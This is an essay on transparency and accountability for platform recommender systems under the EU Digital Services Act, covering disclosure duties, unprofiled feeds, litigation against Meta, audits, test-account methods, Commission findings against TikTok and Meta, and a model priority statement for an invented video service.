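Article 27 of the DSA applies to all online platforms except those run by small businesses. The text published by the Council of the EU requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options for changing them. These are the criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees, and the platform must also give the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several versions of a ranking, people must be able to switch between them directly and easily from the part of the app that shows the ranked items.

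Article 38 also requires very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, interpret this duty as covering search engines and personalised advertisements too. In August 2026 the European Union added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to its list of very large services.

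The duty to give reasons comes closest to requiring a priority statement. A video service that moves insulting videos down because it wants calmer debate may have to tell its users so, but only if insults are among its most significant criteria. A less significant criterion can still change a list. In the hospital example, the nurse's column overtook the mocking post when discourse had only a quarter of the weight of engagement.

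An operator can also give a very bland reason, such as "to give you the best experience". Neither article requires it to name the people who lose out, report who made the decision, or mention an interest it has ignored.

The platform-to-business regulation also puts its explanation for sellers in the terms and conditions, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

### What platforms currently tell people

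Spotify last updated its explanation of recommendations on 12 March 2026. Article 27 of the DSA is a useful standard to compare the explanation with, although it may not cover all of Spotify. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and spreads what its users provide, and Spotify licenses much of its music from record labels.

Spotify's page describes the system well. It lists the main inputs in ordinary words, with examples: the listener's "taste profile" (built from searches, plays, skips and saves), facts such as age and language, trends among other users, and the characteristics of the content. Spotify calls the taste profile the most important input, but the only reason it gives is that it believes this creates "the best overall user experience". The page also lists controls, such as excluding a playlist from the taste profile or hiding a song for 30 days, but none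 of them turns the taste profile off altogether.

Spotify comes closest to stating its priorities at the end, where it writes that it prioritises listener satisfaction but that in some cases commercial considerations may influence recommendations, "such as the cost of content or whether we can monetise it". A listener can't tell from this whether "some cases" means one recommendation in ten or one in ten thousand. Spotify gives Discovery Mode as an example and says that it charges a commission, but it doesn't give the rate or mention the songs that are displaced.

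The company's terms go further. According to ConductAtlas' *Spotify Terms and Conditions*, a page on a site that analyses such documents, they allow commercial considerations, including agreements with third parties, to influence which content is selected and where it is placed in any part of the service. The page raises concerns about an "undisclosed" layer of promotion, although the clause does disclose it, in a document that few listeners will open.

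X publishes the weights in its formula, which is more precise than any help page. But users can't tell from a weight why X chose it, especially when part of the weight only corrects for how rare an action is.

Item explanations are most detailed for advertisements, where the law is stricter. Article 26 of the DSA requires information about each advertisement, while Article 27 requires information only about the system in general. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius looked at some of these explanations in November 2024. Facebook told one of them that he was seeing an advertisement because of his language, age and location, and because he had interacted with advertisements about video games, productivity and clothing. LinkedIn listed facts such as his employer's size and his inferred seniority, without explaining how they mattered. As they describe them, neither explanation mentioned anyone's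 interests but the advertiser's.

### The option without profiling

Most of the litigation has been about whether people can find the unprofiled feed and stay on it. Meta announced one for Facebook and Instagram in 2023. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, Meta hid it behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. The group also complained that the apps returned people to the profiled feed when they moved around within an app or reopened it.

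Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court held that Meta had failed to comply with Article 27, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court ordered Meta to make the option directly accessible for the home page, reels and comments, and to stop resetting people's choice (DLA Piper, 2025). DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) says Meta changed its Dutch apps in January 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeal on 10 March (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). It also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

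These were preliminary proceedings in one country, and the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether private groups can enforce the DSA in this way. Regulators have also begun to act. In May 2026 the Irish media regulator opened two investigations into whether Meta's designs keep people from choosing the unprofiled feed (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Meta denies any breach (Irish Examiner, *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*). The European Commission is investigating the fashion retailer Shein, partly for a lack of transparency about its recommenders (Law Society of Ireland, *Fashion platform Shein faces EU probe*, 2026). Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

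The right to an unprofiled feed is valuable, but it does little for societal interests. Article 38 restricts the use of personal data but leaves the operator free to rank by engagement. A feed of the country's most-commented posts would comply, and its posts could well be angrier than those in the feed it replaced. A person who switches also protects only their own feed, which does not help the wildlife reserve.

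### How hard the notices are to find

In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for every cue that could inform users about a decision by the platform's algorithms. They found 210, including labels, menu entries and help pages, and recorded how many actions it took to reach each one.

| Subject of the cue | Number | Visible beside the item | Links to a record people can check | Offers a way to contest the decision |
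|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and similar decisions | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Ranking cues were the most numerous but the least likely to appear beside the item. This fits the law, which requires an explanation for each advertisement but not for each post, though Guo and Wei also point out that public archives of advertisements are well established. Only 9% of all cues described a control's scope or duration. Someone who taps "see less" on a video about diets usually can't know whether this affects one creator or the whole subject, or how long the effect will last.

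The counts describe cues on particular accounts at particular times, and platforms often change their apps. The counts don't measure how many people see each cue. The coding scheme also has no separate category for priority statements, so we can't tell from the study how rare such statements are.

### What users want and understand

The best-known interviews on this subject are several years old. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at an American university, half of them in computing or related fields. Most had a reasonable idea of how recommenders use their data, but very few had considered whether a recommender is fair to the people whose items it ranks. After a short discussion, many thought such fairness was important, though most still weren't sure how it would affect their own recommendations.

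Most participants wanted organisations to describe their fairness goals to users in some way, but they differed on where. One expected to find them on an "about us" page, while another preferred features inside the service, like Spotify's "New Music Fridays". The interviewers also asked how Kiva, their case study, could explain a fairness-aware ranking of loans. Several participants favoured one general explanation for all the recommendations over a separate one on each loan, and one liked the idea of scrolling down for more detail. One participant wanted the explanations on individual loans to be short and simply worded.

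Sonboli and colleagues concluded from this that an operator should define its fairness goal, disclose why it chose that goal, and avoid nudging people towards the "fair" choice. Avoiding nudges is hard because many participants wanted to know how lending to people in an underfunded region could do good, and a sentence about that on a loan page is a nudge, even if it is meant to educate. One participant suggested a safer approach, in which the operator briefly explains that it has changed the ranking, then shows the whole list without singling out any item.

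The study also has serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Students who have just heard from an interviewer that fairness matters may agree out of politeness, and few people want to sound indifferent to poor borrowers. The students might also care less about fairness between sellers of phone cases than between borrowers.

More recent work has focused on control. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a clickable mock-up based on TikTok. Sliders set how much each type of personal data should count, and a coloured icon on each video showed which type had contributed most. Turning up the slider for past behaviour should make more green icons appear. Participants found that such features helped them understand and influence their recommendations. Wu and colleagues criticise existing "Why you see this" notices for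 offering only high-level categories, and their icons are a clear improvement. But every slider in this data panel concerns the user's own data, so even an ambitious transparency design can leave out everyone else who affected the ranking.

None of these studies observed whether people read or act on such notices in daily life. The closest evidence is discouraging. A short text about gender bias did not significantly change how people rated course recommendations in the German experiment, and a plain statement of a product's environmental advantage did not significantly change what people chose. These results matter less for a priority statement than for a nudge, because a priority statement is meant to let people judge the operator, which they can do without changing what they watch.

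An operator could test understanding by showing the statement to a random group of users, then asking them and a control group a week later which kinds of videos the service ranks lower. With about 2,100 people per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 30% to 34%. Meta could also publish the share of Dutch users who chose the unprofiled feed before and after January 2026, which would be better evidence about the effect of buttons than interviews.

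### A model statement

Tarn is an invented video service with 20 million users in the EU, where anyone can upload videos. Its priority statement might look like this:

**Whose interests our recommendations serve** (updated 1 December 2026)

We order videos mainly by how likely you are to finish them and to tell us afterwards that you were glad you watched. We also favour ourselves. Our own productions get a 5% higher score, which gives them about 1 in 40 places that would otherwise go to somebody else's video. For the sake of other people, we do the following:

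| | Public discourse | Marginalised communities | Ecology | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Recommend fewer political videos that insult people for their views | Give disabled creators the same reach as others with similar videos, by trying out more videos from small channels | Cut viewing that nobody chose, by leaving autoplay off until you turn it on | Keep moderators, including contractors' staff, below 60 minutes of violent video per shift |
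| **Measure** | Share of political views that go to insulting videos, according to reviewers who watch a random sample | Median views of a new video, from a survey of 3,000 volunteers | Electricity per user per year for servers, networks and screens | Share of shifts above the limit |
| **Latest figure** | 6% (last year 11%, target 5%) | 8% fewer views than other creators (last year 9%, target 3%) | 23.1 kWh (last year 24.3). The true figure could be half or double this | 3% (last year 14%, target 0%) |
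| **What it cost, and whom** | We lost 1.2% of viewing time. Some satirists lost viewers because our software took jokes for insults | We lost 0.3% of viewing time. The largest channels lost 2% of their views | We lost 5% of viewing time and the advertising income from it | Violent videos that you report now stay up for 50 minutes on average, up from 40 |
| **Who decided** | Our head of product. A panel of 24 viewers wanted a stricter rule | Our head of product, with 12 disabled creators who could veto the change | Our board | Our operations director and the moderators' representatives |
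| **How to object** | Creators can ask a person to check a video again. We answer within 14 days | Write to the creators' panel. You don't need an account | Turn autoplay on in settings, or write to the board | Moderators can go to an outside ombudsman. Anyone else can write to the operations director |

We do not yet measure how changes to our ranking affect creators' incomes, so those incomes do not influence the ranking. You can use the menu at the top of the home page to see a feed that ignores your viewing history.

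All of this fits on one page. The row on losses is the most important and the one companies will most want to leave out. Tarn bears much of the loss itself, but satirists, large channels and people who report violent videos also bear some. If Tarn reported only its own losses, it would look more generous than it is, and the satirists would not learn why their audience had shrunk.

The other entries make it harder to publish only good news. They show that Tarn missed all three targets it set and that disabled creators have gained almost nothing in a year. Tarn has no target for electricity, and a reader may wonder why. The entry on who decided records that the viewers' panel disagreed, so a journalist would know whom to contact. Tarn also admits, in the sentence about creators' incomes, that an unmeasured interest gets a weight of zero.

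Sonboli and colleagues suggest letting people choose personalisation over fairness. Tarn allows this where the choice mainly affects the person making it, as with autoplay, although autoplay's emissions also affect other people. It doesn't let viewers opt out of the limit on moderators' shifts.

### Where to put it

The number of actions below is the median that Guo and Wei recorded for comparable places.

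| Place | Actions to reach it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions | 5 | Article 27 requires the main parameters here | Few people read them |
| Label on an item | 0 | People see it when they choose | It has no room for costs and can expose creators |
| Notice in the feed | 0 | It can reach every active user | People close it and forget it |
| Yearly report | 5 | It has room for methods and past figures | Its readers are mostly specialists |

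The number of steps to a page greatly affects how many people reach it. If half the people still looking gave up at each step, 25% would reach a page two steps away, but only about 3% would reach one five steps away.

Labels suit only some of the interests. A label can usefully compare the emissions of two flights. But a label reading "recommended to support disabled creators" would reveal a creator's disability, which she may not want strangers to know about, and would invite hostile viewers to look for her. Labels also can't appear on items that users don't see, so a viewer has nothing to tap to find out why a video has dropped to 40,000th place.

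Tarn should therefore give the statement a permanent page and link to it from the menu beside the feed, so that users can reach it in about two actions. The terms should contain the main parameters, as the law requires, and a link to the figures, which change too often to belong in a contract. A notice should appear in the feed only when a priority changes, because people would soon learn to close a weekly notice unread. The yearly report can explain how the reviewers choose their sample and what the viewers' panel said.

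### Objections to publishing it

People already face more notices than they can read. Guo and Wei found 74 types of cue in six apps, and 55% of all the cues they recorded gave users no action to take. An operator could remove some of those to make room for a priority statement. Most users still won't read it, but a statement can work with few readers. If one union official notices that moderators' shifts have got worse, or one disabled creator notices that a figure has fallen from 9% to 8%, others will hear about it. The statement should be short and plain enough for anyone to read, but it would be dishonest to count everyone who could have read it as informed.

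A better objection is that creators who know what the ranking rewards will try to game it. Some of this is welcome. If creators learn that Tarn ranks insults lower and stop insulting people, the policy has worked. But others may learn to fool the software, perhaps by swapping insults for sarcasm that it can't detect. Tarn can reduce this risk by publishing its goal and results but not the signals its software looks for. The 6% figure comes from human reviewers, so if creators did fool the software, everyone could see it rise.

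Companies will also object that their rankings are trade secrets. Article 27 contains no exception for trade secrets, and the omission seems deliberate, because Article 40 lets a platform ask for changes to a researcher's data request if granting it would endanger them. An operator might still rely on general trade-secret law. But the model statement contains almost nothing about how Tarn's software works, and X publishes far more. The sensitive part is the loss of viewing time, since a rival would be interested to learn that switching off autoplay reduces it by 5%. Tarn could give a range instead, such as 3–6%, which would tell users nearly as much.

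Readers are right to be suspicious when a company advertises its own good deeds. Admitting drawbacks may help. *Why should I not follow you?* (Polleti, de Souza and Cozman, 2020) describes a test in which 31 students received smartphone recommendations, first with a reason to buy the phone and then with a reason for and a reason against. The reason against was a merit of a competing phone, such as a longer battery life. Most students agreed that the balanced version increased their trust and taught them more about the phones. However, everyone saw it second, it contained twice as many reasons, and students were asked whether it was better than the first. If admitting a drawback does make people trust a shop, a cynical shop will admit a small one to gain that trust. Tarn's statement is more useful than ordinary publicity because its entries stay the same every year, whatever the results, but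 only outsiders can settle whether the figures are true.

The most serious worry is that platforms will disclose how their recommenders work instead of changing them. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, its preliminary finding that the feed breaks the DSA. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The finding concerns how TikTok assessed and reduced this risk under Articles 34 and 35, not what it told users. A notice that the feed recommends more of whatever people watch would describe the problem accurately, but an unhappy teenager who read it would still get the same videos.

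An operator shouldn't treat a priority statement as permission. A viewer who accepts the terms can't consent on behalf of the moderator or the satirist, and offering another feed in a menu doesn't make the default feed harmless. Tarn could commit in its statement to acting if it misses a target two years running, for example by letting the disabled creators' panel decide how many places Tarn reserves for small channels. Tarn would then have something to lose by publishing a bad figure, which might also tempt it to make the figure look better than it is.

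## Checking stated priorities against the system's behaviour

Tarn, the invented video service, tells its users that insulting videos receive 6% of its political video views. An outsider could check this by drawing a random sample of those views, asking people to rate the videos and calculating the share rated insulting. A sample of 1,000 views would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 6% from last year's 11%. Accuracy to within half a point would take about 8,700 views.

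Rating that many videos is tedious but possible. Drawing the sample is harder, because only Tarn has a complete record of what people watched. Outsiders have to persuade or compel an operator to open its records, or collect their own evidence.

### Internal logs and researchers' access

Logs are the best evidence of what a recommender did, and the A/B tests recorded in them can also show what caused it. They can reveal facts that are very hard to discover from outside. TikTok, for example, has changed its feed to try to stop it from repeatedly showing people the same harmful subject. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal review found the company had withheld such changes from about 10% of its users, who served as a control group. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about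 sadness and suicide.

The review can't show that the safeguard would have saved him. But a public promise to limit such repetition would have been untrue for one user in ten. Keeping a small group on the old version is reasonable for an ordinary ranking change, but it is much harder to defend when the company expects the new version to protect people from serious harm.

Logs are also limited to what the operator chose to record, under its own definitions. Tarn's figure for moderators' shifts depends on which videos it tags as violent, and its logs contain nothing about people who have never used the service.

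Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms. This can give them figures for a whole population of users instead of a few volunteers. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, so a study of couriers' pay would be unlikely to qualify. Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and they usually can't run their own experiments on the platform.

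### What the auditors did

Very large platforms must also pay an independent firm to audit them every year. Auditors can inspect documents, settings and samples of code, interview managers, and watch a procedure or repeat it themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors used these powers in four reports from 2024, the first year of audits. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

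The auditors had to establish, among other things, whether users can change how the recommender works. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that a user's choices influence the main parameters. This was the right kind of test, because it examined the system's behaviour. But EY did not report how large the influence was, so a setting that replaced one video in a hundred might have passed.

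For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed only that the control existed and was "directly and easily accessible". Its reports on the two services are nearly identical, even though the services differ. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Meta in October 2025 nevertheless found a breach of the same article. The apps may have changed after the audit period ended in June 2024, but EY's confident conclusion evidently did not guarantee that a court would agree.

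KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the period, because the company had changed its recommender and KPMG could not get enough evidence on all the changes. This is the least satisfying of the answers but probably the most candid. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties. This pattern gives auditors a reason not to disclose what they couldn't check, especially since the platform chooses and pays them.

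The EU's audit rules do little to prevent this because they require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable without specifying how much is enough. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating the audit firms or paying for audits with public money, which would weaken the financial tie but still leave auditors without guidance on what to measure.

The study has limits. It covers only the published versions of the reports, which omit confidential technical annexes, and later audits may be better. The researchers also conduct the kind of test they recommend instead.

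Audits are still useful for checking things that nobody can see in a feed, such as security and who is responsible for what. But they cover legal duties and official codes of conduct, so they would not cover Tarn's own promise to its moderators. With 20 million users in the EU, Tarn is also too small to need an audit or to receive data requests under Article 40.

### Tests by automated accounts

A test account is a profile that a program, or sometimes a paid person, operates according to a script. The testers choose a question, create accounts that differ in one respect, run them on the service for days or weeks, and compare the recommendations each account receives.

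This could supply what the audits lacked. Suppose testers run 100 accounts that watch weight-loss videos until these make up 30% of each feed. Half of the accounts then press "not interested" on every such video for a day. In those accounts the share falls to 10% the next day but is back at 25% two weeks later, while in the others it stays at 30%. A single comparison before and after would record a working control. The longer test would reveal that most of the effect had worn off. (The numbers are invented.)

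Test accounts are particularly useful for exposing false explanations because the testers know everything an account has done. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed them.

Solarova and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a platform uses profiling to target advertisements at minors, which the DSA forbids. They would give accounts aged 14–17 and 18–25 the same interests, run them for 20 days, and conclude that the platform profiles minors if the minors don't get significantly fewer advertisements that match their interests. That result wouldn't be enough to show profiling. A test with few accounts will often miss a real difference, so it could wrongly implicate a platform. An advertisement for make-up may also match the video it accompanies rather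 than the viewer. It would be safer to give some of the minors a history of gaming videos and others a history of beauty videos, and then show both groups the same videos. If their advertisements still differed by more than chance, the platform would probably be using their histories.

Even well-designed tests can show only how a recommender treats scripted accounts like these. Scripts don't behave like people, and small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that few such tests have been easy to replicate. Platforms also change quickly, and the TikTok explanations had disappeared from the app by the time they wrote their paper. A test can therefore show that the feed leads some users to harmful videos, but not how many real users it affects.

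### Donated data and released code

Data from real users can help to fill that gap. Binns and colleagues relied on drivers' own files to study Uber's pricing, and browser extensions can record volunteers' feeds. Tarn's users could request their viewing histories under data protection law and pass them on. Such data establish what happened to the donors, but not that everyone had the same experience, since people who dislike insults might be keener to take part. They also rarely show why the operator ranked something as it did.

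Released code shows more directly why a system ranks posts as it does. The formula in X's code, for example, includes none of the four interests. But outsiders can't be sure that the published code is the code that runs, and the predictions depend on a trained model and on each viewer's history. Researchers can still check simple rules by comparing the code with volunteers' feeds. If X lowers the score of an author's second and third posts, for instance, one author's posts should seldom dominate a volunteer's feed.

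### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

A regulator can combine these methods and compel a company to hand over documents. The European Commission did so in three cases in 2026. In each, it examined whether the platform had properly assessed a risk and whether its safeguards worked, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require.

The European Commission announced its first finding, on features that keep people scrolling, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). In July it followed with *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) details the November finding, which concerns "rabbit holes" of repeated, potentially harmful content.

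| | TikTok, February | Meta, July | TikTok, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaw in the risk assessment** | Ignored minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Ignored minors' use at night and how reels and stories can lead to compulsive use | Did not properly assess how the feed leads to repeated exposure |
| **Weak safeguards** | Screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss, parental controls that take time and skill | The same, and mental health tips on a separate page | Measures to vary the feed, and a "not interested" button that viewing time can outweigh |
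| **Changes asked for** | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender depend less on engagement | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, improve the controls, test the algorithm regularly |

In all three cases the Commission compared a safeguard's purpose with its effect. An auditor could confirm that a screen-time reminder exists, but the reminder achieves little if teenagers dismiss it and keep scrolling.

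The November case examines the ranking most closely. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because the harm comes from repetition. Officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while.

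*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok's own 2025 risk report identifies rabbit holes, or repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content", as a risk. But TikTok rated this risk together with others, including dangerous challenges and extended use, so readers can't tell how it rated rabbit holes alone. It rated the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

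Removing viewing time from the ranking would be a drastic change, because it is one of the most plentiful signals an operator has. It also wouldn't remove every misunderstanding. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people also like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it. The Commission's press release doesn't explain what the regular tests should look like, which is a serious omission after the 2024 audits.

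TikTok rejects both findings against it. A spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The company called the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Meta has the right to inspect the Commission's files and respond in writing. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis in Meta's case contestable and stresses the decision's strategic and symbolic side. The DSA requires effective measures but doesn't ban autoplay or infinite scroll, so Meta could argue that other measures would be enough.

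The Commission's preliminary findings set out its case against a company before it has considered the company's full defence, so they do not prove that TikTok or Meta broke the law. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose fines. Hajdari calculates in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) that Meta's maximum fine could exceed $12 billion. The first two fines under the DSA were much smaller, at €120 million for X and €200 million for Temu.

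The proceedings against TikTok began in February 2024. By 6 November 2026 they had led to five preliminary findings but no final decision with consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The Commission could order interim measures if users faced serious harm. It was still investigating rabbit holes on Instagram and had made no finding on them.

The Commission's evidence deserves the same scrutiny as a platform's. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that companies can't game them. This is sensible during an investigation, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. The Commission also has a stake in the result. Officials described the November case as a "scene setter" for a law it proposed in September, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Publishing the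 methods after a final decision would let others judge whether the 20,000 videos support the decision.

### Signs of an empty commitment

Most people who read a company's priorities will never see its logs. They can still look for signs that a priority has no effect on the ranking:

- **Nobody measures it, or the measure concerns something else.** Isola points out that TikTok supported its medium rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Its measures to vary the feed apply to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether they work. TikTok also counts how many people use its tools and not what the tools achieve, and it doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates.
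- **Nobody is responsible for it.** A company should be able to name a person who answers for the figure and can stop a launch that would worsen it. The fairness teams that Yan and colleagues heard about could mostly only advise.
- **No test has ever lost to it.** Suppose 30 of Tarn's tests in a year raised both viewing time and the share of insulting videos. If Tarn launched all 30 changes, its concern for public discourse made no difference. It would be more convincing if Tarn could list the profitable changes it had rejected.
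- **Nobody else can reproduce the figure.** EY reported that YouTube could tell minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither the method nor an error rate. A reader has no way of knowing whether this means 99% or 70%.

A single sign proves little, because a new priority may not have faced a difficult test yet and a small company may not be able to afford a good measure. But a priority that still shows all four signs after two or three years is almost certainly just publicity. A company can also avoid all four by choosing a target it has already met, so readers should also look at last year's figure.

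### Which interests the checks reach

The Commission's three cases concern the health of users, especially minors, which the DSA rightly protects. None is mainly about public discourse, marginalised communities, ecology or workers. Of the changes, turning off autoplay would also save electricity, and making the feed depend less on engagement might make it less hostile, but nobody would be checking for either effect.

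| Interest | What outsiders can check now | What they mostly can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public discourse | Which posts a feed promotes, with test accounts and volunteers' feeds | Whether the ranking changes what politicians and journalists write |
| Marginalised communities | Whether accounts that differ only in gender or age get different jobs or advertisements | Whether creators from a group lose reach, since outsiders seldom know who belongs to it |
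| Ecology | The order of products or flights, compared with published footprints | The electricity a recommender uses, and what people would otherwise have bought |
| Workers | Drivers' pay and waiting time, from the data they request | What moderators see, especially if a contractor employs them |

Public discourse gets the most attention, because very large platforms must assess risks to it and researchers can request data about it. For marginalised communities, the audits only lightly cover the ban on targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocks advertisements that use forbidden keywords. For Facebook and Instagram, EY noted that contracts made whoever controlled an advertiser's data responsible for it. Neither check would catch an advertiser who reached the same people by targeting permitted interests.

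Different laws protect workers. In countries that have adopted the Platform Work Directive, its evaluations may be a better check than an audit, because the workers' representatives who take part know what a bad week is like for workers. Ecology has the weakest protection because the DSA doesn't list it as a risk, so an auditor has no reason to ask about it unless the platform raises it.

An operator can invite checks that the law doesn't require. Tarn could let its viewers' panel draw 1,000 views of political videos from its logs each month, without the viewers' names, and publish the panel's count next to its own. It could also give the moderators' representatives the shift records and let a university meter some of its servers. The first check would cost very little, because Tarn's reviewers already watch a random sample.
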